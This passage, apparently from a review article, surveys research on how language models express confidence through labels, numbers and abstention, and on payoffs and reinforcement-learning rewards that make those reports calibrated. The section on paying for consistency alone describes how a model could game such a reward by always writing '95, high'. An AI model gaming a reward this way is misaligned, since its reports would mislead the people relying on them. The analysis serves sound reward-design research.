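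The analysis fits a straight line that predicts the label from token-probability confidence, then subtracts that prediction from the label. The difference, called the *residual*, is how far the label sits above or below the prediction. Kumaran argues that if the label is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and predict nothing. The residual predicted the decision in all eight rows, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49. The reverse analysis, which subtracts from token-probability confidence the part predicted by the label, left a residual that predicted both, with medians of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision. Kumaran concludes that a label reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right.

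The argument works only if the noise enters when the model writes the label. If the model instead forms one estimate of its chance of being right, and both the label and the decision draw on it, an error in that estimate will push them in the same direction. The residual will then predict the decision but not correctness, as in the data, even if the model has no separate readiness to commit.

In some rows the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5. Reports with few distinct values can produce such results artificially, though Kumaran treats them as evidence that the label contains no extra information about correctness. Gemma 4's numbers on MMLU-Pro were nearly all 100, so subtracting a line that rises with token-probability confidence left a residual that mostly falls as that confidence rises. The residual's AUROC was 0.22, close to the 0.20 that would result from exactly reversing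 the token-probability ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.80. The same reversal happens on a smaller scale among answers that share a label.

The evidence that labels and decisions have a common source is stronger. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before the prompt that offers abstention. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence, along a direction specific to its labels, also made it abstain more often. These results fit a common source that is either a readiness to commit or an imperfect estimate of correctness.

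Under both explanations, a freely chosen label is a better guide to whether the model would stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. A band rule that defines "high" as at least 80% correct is meant to tie the word to correctness. But if the rule takes its scores from the model's stated numbers, the labels will still have the same weakness, because most of those numbers had it too.

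### Words, refusals and numbers in one small model

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* compares the formats on questions where the right level of certainty follows from logic. In a typical story, an object is hidden in one of three boxes. The model should be certain where the object is if the story rules out two boxes, and should express uncertainty if it rules out only one. The false-certainty rates given earlier, 14% in words and 80% in numbers on a scale from 1 to 5, come from Qwen3-4B's replies to 300 uncertain stories. When the model could answer "I don't know", the rate was 27%.

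The comparison is uneven. In the numeric format the model never states an answer, so a 5 might mean it is certain, correctly, that the story does not settle the question. But only a 5 counted as certain, so the 80% excludes replies of 4. The figure for words leaves out 61 replies that mostly listed the remaining boxes or repeated the clues. Counting them would lower that figure to about 11%.

The study also identified 20 internal features (patterns of activation) that make the model more likely to use words such as "might" and "could". Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 falsely certain verbal replies and changed 30 of 82 wrong commitments to "I don't know". It corrected only 1 of 241 falsely certain numbers, because the model was already giving "5" an average probability of 95%. In this model, words and refusals depend partly on the same features, which barely affect the number. This agrees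 with the Qwen2.5 experiment, where the correlation between labels and decisions was the highest of the three.

### Whether a mismatch is a warning or noise

If a model gives an answer a confidence score of 95 but calls itself unsure or declines to answer, the disagreement may be a sign that the answer is doubtful, or it may be a chance effect of the wording that would disappear if someone asked again.

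Models can abstain more often on questions they get wrong, while also abstaining on many they get right. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 questions incorrectly both times it was asked. When it had the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, compared with 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in Kumaran's data on SimpleQA, where it withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its correct ones. The answers it gave were about 80% accurate, compared with 64% when the withheld answers are included, but it answered only 28% of the questions.

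The best estimate of noise comes from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). It took 99 trivia answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and asked again for confidence in the same answers, using reworded prompts. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which was then subtracted from 1. Scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed 80. Under the three-label rule, those answers would gain or lose the label "high" because of the wording. Part of the change in Claude's scores may be random, since its replies were not deterministic. Each model made only eight or nine errors, too few to show whether the answers that crossed 80 were more often wrong.

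Noise alone would have to be much larger to explain the low correlations. If two reports measure the same thing and differ only by independent random error, their correlation is

√(a × b)

where a and b are each report's correlation with a repeat of itself. For a correlation of 0.13, a and b would have to average about 0.13, so that asking for the number twice would give almost unrelated results. Scores that move by only 4 to 8 points look steadier than that, although Meyer and colleagues tested different and more capable models.

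Many mismatches between a model's confidence reports are systematic. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models on MMLU-Pro. The models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above their token-probability confidence on the same questions. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal shifted the results by less than 10 points in four of the five. A gap that appears on nearly every question doesn't help a reader judge a particular answer, so a mismatch is informative only if it is larger than usual for that model.

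The choice of cut-off between bands can also create an apparent pattern of mismatches. With a cut-off of 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues found 90 answers with low label-based confidence and high agreement between samples, and only 9 with the reverse. The recalibrated label confidence was almost never above 0.5, so very few answers could count as high on that measure, and the imbalance need not mean that the labels were too cautious. Without the cut-off, the average difference between the two measures was close to zero.

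For a band rule, the important question is whether the label adds information about correctness once the number is known. Kumaran's regressions are the closest test of this. They predict correctness from the label, the number and token-probability confidence together, and give each predictor's unique share of the explained variation. The label's unique share was between 0.2% and 13%, while that of token probabilities was between 42% and 87%. When the regressions predicted the decision instead, the label's unique share reached 59% in one case and the number's reached 64% in another. In these models, a disagreement between label and number therefore mostly helps predict whether the model will commit. The regressions also controlled for token probabilities, so the label might add more for users who cannot see them.

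Replacing each label a model gives with the label the rule assigns to its number would help some models and hurt others. On MMLU-Pro, it would label about 99% of Gemma 4's answers "high", although only 60% of them were correct. It would also discard labels with an AUROC of 0.64 and use numbers with an AUROC of 0.50 instead. On SimpleQA, Qwen 3's numbers had an AUROC of 0.63 and its labels 0.56, so replacing the labels could make them slightly more informative.

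A developer can check which case applies by collecting a label and a number for each answer to questions with known answers, then comparing success rates between labels among answers with the same number. In the earlier example of free labels at a score of 95, the rates were 87% for "high" and 60% for "medium". With 45 "high" answers and 15 "medium" ones, that difference would be about two standard errors. Detecting a difference between 85% and 80% by the same standard would take about 460 answers with each label. Repeating the test with reworded prompts would show whether the same answers keep the lower label.

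## Whether models follow a stated threshold

A developer can decide how bad a wrong answer is, write the resulting threshold t into the prompt, and let the model apply it. Kalai and colleagues propose doing this in existing benchmarks. They want models to show *behavioral calibration*, which means that at every t, the model answers the questions on which its chance of being right is above t and says "I don't know" to the rest. The model doesn't have to state a score, so a researcher can test for behavioral calibration by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at several thresholds.

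One argument for stating the threshold is that, without it, no single model can be best for every penalty on mistakes. A model that guesses when unsure scores higher than a cautious one if the penalty is small, but lower if it is large. If the prompt gives the threshold, one model can adapt to both cases, much as students guess less in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks compliance with a threshold t into three requirements: the model must be able to abstain, it must compare a probability with t, and that probability must be a usable estimate of its chance of being right. A model that abstains on every question meets only the first, although its abstention rate might suggest that it is following a strict threshold.

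### One line about abstaining

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. In the prompt, Moon told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and that an abstention would earn a fraction t of the credit for a correct answer. Another version of the prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

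The table gives abstention rates for the 12 checkpoints and for some of the individual models, including three larger ones that Moon tested separately.

| Model | No added line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Added line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
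| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 67% | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Making the threshold stricter, from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9, lowered the rate slightly, by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no threshold or scoring rule.

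An abstention rate of 93% at t = 0.5 can't rise much further. But Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B started with much lower rates, and theirs rose by only about 3 points.

Changing the wording affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. Moon wrote two paraphrases of the rule at t = 0.75. The model abstained 35% of the time with one and 10% with the other. With a line that allowed it to say "I don't know" but set no threshold, it abstained 55% of the time.

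Without the added line, all 12 checkpoints averaged between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question at t = 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points. Each would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

### Checking the same question at several thresholds

If a model assigns a 70% probability to its answer about a river's length being correct, it should answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 and abstain at 0.75 and 0.9. If the probability were 95%, it should answer at all three. Whatever the probability, a compliant model never abstains on a question at one threshold and then answers it at a stricter one. A researcher can look for such reversals without knowing the model's probability or the right answer.

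Moon asked each question at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the added line. The checkpoints reversed themselves on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the worst did so on 40.1%. A compliant model could reverse itself in this way only if the stated threshold changed its belief about its answer. Moon could not rule that out, and some reversals may also be noise.

The added line reduced reversals to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions. This is weak evidence of compliance, because a model that always abstains would have no reversals. The released OLMo 3, for example, acted as if 483 of its 500 answers had less than an even chance of being right. When Moon made it answer those 483 questions, it got 32% right. Declining all of them was better than answering all of them, but it lost about 155 correct answers.

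### Supplying the probability

A model may fail to follow the threshold t because it cannot estimate how likely it is to be right. Moon tested this by giving the models the probability. Each prompt showed a question and the model's own earlier answer, stated that the answer had a c% chance of being correct, gave the threshold rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

If c is 70, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. If c is 40 or 95, the change in t should make no difference. Moon therefore measured

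responsiveness = D(60, 70, 80, 85) − D(20, 40, 95)

where D is the average fall in the probability of giving the answer when t rises from 0.5 to 0.9, at the values of c in brackets. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores t scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is harsh on models that change their behaviour gradually, since even a gradual response centred on the right thresholds can score as low as 0.22, but 0.037 is far below that too.

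In some models, the result reflects more than the comparison with t. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, average responsiveness rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Some small models can evidently make the comparison from numbers alone but barely do so when the prompt includes a real answer.

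Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with a real answer, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 questions. But their abstention rates barely changed with t when they had to judge their own chance of being right.

### Raising the penalty

A prompt can state the penalty for a wrong answer and leave the model to work out the threshold. Wang and colleagues gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, prompts of this kind. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, a penalty of λ points sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

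On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, abstention rates stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose to 100. Stated confidence did not change much, so increased confidence does not explain why the models kept answering. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, and its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence on only 19% of the questions.

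Applying the threshold in code raised every model's payoff, but none reached zero, the payoff for always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came closest, rising from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Qwen3-Next-Think rose only from −0.79 to −0.37. Its average stated confidence was 94%, about 80 percentage points above its accuracy, so many wrong answers still cleared the threshold. The model's own decisions were also poor, but they were nearly consistent with its stated confidence. Judged by that confidence, it lost less through bad decisions than any of the other nine models.

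Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also varied the payoffs for correct answers and abstentions. If a correct answer earns R, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering is worthwhile when

p > (β + γ) / (R + β)

They tested extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini with PopQA questions. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess and counted how many right and wrong answers it had withheld. The break-even probabilities below follow from the formula.

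| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even probability | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 10% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | above 1 | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, even though it should have made the model withhold nearly everything. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but smaller than it should have been. Under the last set of payoffs, an abstention earned 40 times as much as a correct answer, so the model should never have answered. It gave 68% of its correct answers anyway.

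In Moon's experiments, raising t, the reward for abstaining, had little effect. Moon suggests that models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of the reward. That may hold for moderate rewards, but GPT-5 mini did respond when t rose from 0.4 to 40.

The full I-CALM prompt combines payoffs with a request for stated confidence and five general principles that contain no numbers, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Adding the principles to the payoffs in the first row raised the share of wrong answers withheld from 48% to 64%, and of correct answers withheld from 10% to 19%. For this model, adding the principles had a larger effect than a hundredfold penalty.

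A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain affected models very differently. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 29%, but Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. Llama mostly reacted to the mention of abstaining, like the small models that were given Moon's added line.

### Confidence does affect abstention

A model can ignore the stated threshold and still use its confidence to decide when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues tested the link between confidence and abstention in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

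In Phase 1, the model had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded its token-probability confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In Phase 2, they added a fifth option, abstaining, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. According to a fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence, even though the prompt contained no threshold.

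In Phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. Its abstention rate was 66.5% when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. This is causal evidence that confidence affects abstention, but it is somewhat indirect because of how the researchers built the steering direction. They contrasted questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the abstention option with questions on which the gap was small. Steering along this direction could change how often Gemma abstains even if the direction does not represent an estimate of being correct.

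Phase 4 tested instructed thresholds from 0 to 100. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, compare the rating with the threshold T, and choose the fifth option if the rating was lower. Abstention rose with T in GPT-4o. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A compliant model would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold T rises above its confidence. GPT-4o is instead equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46 when its confidence is 80%, and at about 10 when its confidence is 60%. Its switch is also gradual. At 80% confidence, the curve predicts that raising T from 50 to 90 increases the chance of abstaining from 53% to 80%, while a compliant model would go from never abstaining to always abstaining.

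GPT-4o was too cautious at low thresholds. Moon points out that the model abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. The best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the threshold would have answered every question.

Gemma's response to the threshold depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The Gemma result therefore reflects a favourable prompt, and a developer who writes a single prompt may see much less abstention. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2.

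### Tests on frontier models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on four leading models of late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, using the wording that Moon later borrowed. All four models abstained more as the threshold t rose.

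Stating the rule also improved the models' scores. The table gives the average points per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point, which corresponds to t = 0.5. In the last column, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
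| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models became more cautious at the stricter thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but still scored below zero without the consistency check. Moon also gave the four released small models questions from a revised version of SimpleQA. They again scored below zero at both thresholds, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

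Moon also describes a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but fewer than they should have, given the payoffs. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected payoff. This fits Moon's finding that some models can compare two numbers more easily when nothing else is in the prompt.

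### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The second and third phases of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment tested whether confidence affects abstention, while Moon and Wang and colleagues tested whether the stated stakes do. A model that always abstains below 77% confidence, whatever the prompt says, has a fixed criterion in signal detection terms. It would respond to confidence but not to the stakes.

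Size seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. The frontier models responded to t and the small ones did not, yet Wang and colleagues found almost no response in Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2, which are much more capable than the models Moon tested.

The wording of the prompts might explain that result. Wang and colleagues stated only a penalty, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 100 means a threshold of 99%. The prompt that worked on GPT-4o included the threshold and an instruction to compare the model's confidence with it. However, Kalai and colleagues found in a small check that frontier models performed similarly whether the prompt described a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining.

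The tests also differed in how the model could abstain. In the instructed-threshold test on GPT-4o, it could write the digit 5, which the prompt described as asking a better-informed model for advice. That is easier and more attractive than leaving a user without an answer. In Moon's prompts without the added line, the model had to find its own way to abstain, and it did not always do so clearly. A grading model counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7% as abstentions not declared there, which a search of first sentences for phrases such as "I don't know" would have missed.

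None of these experiments varied model size, wording and the form of abstention together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Even the responsive models changed their behaviour less than the threshold required. GPT-4o abstained too often at low thresholds, and the four frontier models answered too often at high ones. The instruction "say you are unsure if your score is below 60" may therefore make a model more cautious, but the caution probably won't begin at 60.

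### Applying the threshold in code

If a model does not apply the threshold t reliably, a developer can try to train it to do so, as Moon did with mixed results, or compare the model's score with t in code. Using code guarantees that coverage never rises as t rises, because every answer with a score above 0.9 also has a score above 0.5. The answers that pass may still not be worth giving.

Moon made each model answer every question, then asked it in a new chat whether the answer was true or false. The score was the probability the model gave to "true". Applying a threshold of 0.75 directly to this score lost an average of 0.4 points per question. Moon therefore recalibrated the score, using questions with known answers to convert each value into a success rate. The table compares a threshold on the recalibrated score with the prompt that included the "I abstain" line. Results are averages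 over the 12 checkpoints, and always abstaining earns zero.

| t | Coverage, code | Coverage, prompt | Points, code | Points, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 7% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 8% | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Code had a clear advantage at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 the advantage was small enough to be chance. Answering exactly the questions that the model could get right would have earned about 0.47 points at every threshold, so most of the possible benefit was not achieved. The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones, since Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods answered the same number.

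A model's own decisions about when to abstain can be better than a threshold on its stated confidence. Zong and colleagues compared the two at equal coverage. With the full I-CALM prompt, Llama-3-8B withheld 69% of its wrong answers and 20% of its correct ones, while a threshold on stated confidence withheld 64% and 36%. For GPT-5 mini, the threshold was slightly better.

Recalibration also needs enough labelled questions. For the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, Moon's threshold lost 0.04 points per question when calibrated on 100 questions, gained 0.02 with 200, and gained 0.04 with 2,540.

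The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones that users will ask. When Moon calibrated the threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. They also scored 0.28 points per question lower than they did with the "I abstain" prompt. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the threshold to TriviaQA made the models too cautious instead, though at t = 0.5 they still scored higher than with the prompt.

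In an invented example of how the first kind of transfer can fail, answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on trivia but only 60% of the time on obscure facts. Calibration on trivia turns 0.9 into 80%, so both groups of answers pass a threshold of 0.75. On obscure facts, each answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. Coverage would still fall as t rose, so a developer who checked only coverage would not notice the problem.

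## Rewards and training that give a label content

A band rule defines what "high" is supposed to mean, but it doesn't penalize a model for putting "high" on a wrong answer. An examiner or a training program can add that penalty by attaching marks to the label. The label's meaning then depends on when using it improves the model's expected score.

### Three levels of certainty

In *certainty-based marking*, a student answers each question and chooses a certainty level from 1 to 3. At higher levels, the student gains more marks for a right answer and loses more for a wrong one. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes the scheme that University College London used in its medical exams. In the table, p is the student's probability of being right.

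| Level | Right | Wrong | Expected marks | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | p | below 2/3 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | between 2/3 and 0.8 |
| 3 | +3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | above 0.8 |

Each edge is the value of p at which two levels give the same expected mark. Levels 1 and 2 tie when p = 4p − 2, which gives 2/3, and levels 2 and 3 tie when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which gives 0.8. A student who is 90% sure expects 2.1 marks at level 3, 1.6 at level 2 and 0.9 at level 1. For a student who is 60% sure, the expected marks are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, in the same order.

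The student never states a probability, but each level corresponds to a band of probabilities set by the marks. To get the three-label rule, with edges at 60 and 80, an examiner could instead give 0 for "unsure" whether the answer is right or wrong, +2 for a right answer or −3 for a wrong one labeled "medium", and +3 or −7 for one labeled "high".

The invented model from earlier would earn 210 marks on its 1,000 questions if it always chose level 3, 880 if it chose levels by its stated scores, and 930 if it chose them by its success rates of 80%, 60% and 40%.

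The model also earns more marks when its levels follow the labels it chose freely than when a consistency rule overwrites those labels to match its scores. On the 600 answers it scored 95, it earns 900 marks by assigning level 3 to those it freely called "high" and level 1 to those it called "medium", but 720 by assigning level 3 to all 600.

The incentive to choose the right level is weak near the boundary between two levels. At a probability of 82%, level 3 earns only 0.1 marks more than level 2 on average, so even a student who wants the most marks has little reason to choose carefully between them.

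Gardner-Medwin analysed 17 exams, each with more than 300 students and 250 to 300 true-or-false questions. Certainty-based marks on the odd-numbered questions correlated with those on the even-numbered ones at 0.859, compared with 0.814 for the number of right answers. Some of that increase could come from habits of boldness or caution, which would affect both halves of an exam. But certainty-based marks on one half also predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than the number of right answers on the first half did (0.829 against 0.814), so the certainty levels carried some information about what students knew.

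Most students' success rates at each confidence level fell in the right band. Where they did not, Gardner-Medwin raised the marks to what the best level would have earned. The increase exceeded 2% on 3.1% of papers because of overconfidence and on 18% because of underconfidence. These students had practised with detailed feedback, so the results don't show that telling them the marks for each level would have been enough. Stating the payoffs in a prompt often isn't enough for language models, since many barely respond to them.

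### Paying for consistency alone

Suppose a developer instead trains a model by giving it one point for every report that obeys the band rule. The model can get every point by always writing "95, high", whether its answers are right or wrong. Many small models already give scores near 100, so training would probably produce this behavior quickly.

Adding a separate point for each right answer would not help. It would reward the model for answering correctly, but "95, high" would still earn the full consistency point on every question, and an honest "50, unsure" would earn no more.

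Such a reward treats honest and dishonest reports the same if they obey the rule, but it penalises an informative report that breaks it. For example, a model that writes "95, medium" on its more doubtful answers could earn the point by lowering the score, but it could earn it just as well by changing the label to "high", which removes the warning.

### Which bands a payoff can support

For some sets of labels, no payoffs can make honesty the best choice. *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) gives the conditions under which such payoffs exist when payment depends on the chosen answer and on what later happens. When the answers describe a single probability, each answer must cover one unbroken interval, as Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia explain in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*. Their example is a university that asks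 applicants whether their chance of accepting an offer is high, medium or low, and could refund part of the application fee based on the answer and the applicant's eventual decision.

The reason is that a label's expected payoff is a straight line. If it pays a when the answer is right and b when it is wrong, it is worth

b + (a − b) × p

Suppose a developer wants a model to use the label "clear-cut" for probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and "unclear" for everything between. No set of rewards can make each label the best choice throughout its intended range. Each label's expected reward is a straight-line function of the probability, so the difference between the two is also a straight line. If "clear-cut" has the higher expected reward at both 5% and 95%, it must also have the higher expected reward at 50%. Splitting "clear-cut" into "clearly right" and "clearly wrong" solves the problem.

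A band rule passes this test as long as each label has one band, so suitable payoffs exist for the three-label rule and for the ten-class scale in the DeepMind experiments. But these payoffs give no incentive to distinguish between probabilities in the same band, so a student who is 81% sure and one who is 99% sure should both choose level 3.

### From a few bands to a number

A *proper scoring rule* is a payoff under which stating one's real probability gives the best expected result. The Brier score is the standard example. If a model states q, as a fraction of 1, and is right with probability p, its expected penalty is

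p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q equals p. Small changes to the formula can destroy this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1. Stating 1 would minimize the expected penalty whenever the model was more likely right than wrong.

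Certainty-based marking and the Brier score are closely related. Choosing level 2 instead of level 1 adds a bet that gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. Choosing level 3 adds another bet, which gains 1 or loses 4. Kalai and colleagues proposed these same payoffs for confidence thresholds of 2/3 and 0.8. Each boundary between levels is therefore a threshold, and a student's choice of level shows which bets they accept.

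With a bet at every threshold, the levels become a continuous score. Using the version of the payoff that gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, a model that states q accepts every bet with a threshold below q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its winnings add up to

q × y − q²/2

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* includes a proof that twice this amount equals

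y − (q − y)²

which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. Rewarding accuracy and a calibrated number in this way is therefore the same as paying the model at all thresholds at once.

### Training a model to state a calibrated number

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes replies, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. The usual reward for questions with known answers is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so guessing carries no penalty and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

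In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead used the reward above and called their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer earns 1.00 at a stated confidence of 95% and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer loses 0.90 at 95% and 0.25 at 50%.

An obvious worry is that the model could give answers it knows to be wrong and state a confidence of zero, which would be perfectly calibrated. Under this reward, that doesn't pay. A model that states its real probability p expects

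p − p × (1 − p) = p²

so the answer most likely to be right always earns the most. Damani and colleagues point out that the *logarithmic score*, another proper scoring rule, lacks this guarantee because its penalties have no limit. With natural logarithms, an honest model expects to lose 0.19 on an answer with a 50% chance of being right, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing. Nonsense would be the better choice whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

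The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
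|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

For a band rule, the improvement in AUROC matters most. After ordinary training, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so labels based on it would have been uninformative wherever the bands were set. RLCR made the score informative, and labels computed from it would keep some of that information.

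The information may not have been new to the model. On HotpotQA, the token-probability confidence of the model trained only on right answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's 0.69. Missing paragraphs may also be an easy sign that an answer is doubtful. That can't be the whole explanation, because RLCR had nearly the same AUROC on the other datasets. But its calibration was much worse there, so a label that matches the model's accuracy on HotpotQA may not match it elsewhere.

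*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derived the same reward by averaging threshold-based rewards. The paper trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 when training rewarded only correct answers. GPT-5, without this training, reached 0.71, although it solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved 40%.

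Some of the skill carried over to factual questions, which the small model had not been trained on. Its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70. A smoothed version of its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still very large, because the model's confidence had not fallen nearly enough to match its accuracy of 6%.

A reward gives content only to the report it applies to, as another experiment by Wu and colleagues illustrates. The model stated its confidence in each step of a solution, but the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and on one overall confidence computed from the steps. When the overall confidence was the product of the step confidences, ten steps at 80% gave 11%, so the model could be cautious overall while rating each step as fairly reliable. When it was the lowest step confidence, the model could reach 11% only by giving that figure to at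 least one step. The lowest-confidence version separated right steps from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74 for the product version.

When a model gives a label beside a score, rewarding only the score's calibration gives the model no incentive to choose the label carefully. A developer can either reward the label too or use code to compute it from the trained score. In the second case, the band rule adds no information to the score, but the label is meaningful because the score has been trained for calibration.

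### Why training on stated thresholds failed

A developer who wants the model to make the decision itself can put a threshold t in each training prompt. Wu and colleagues also tried this, calling it *Explicit Risk Thresholding*. They drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule in the prompt, and used the rule's points as rewards.

The trained model abstained at about the same rate at every threshold, and too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning a coherent strategy from so many different thresholds.

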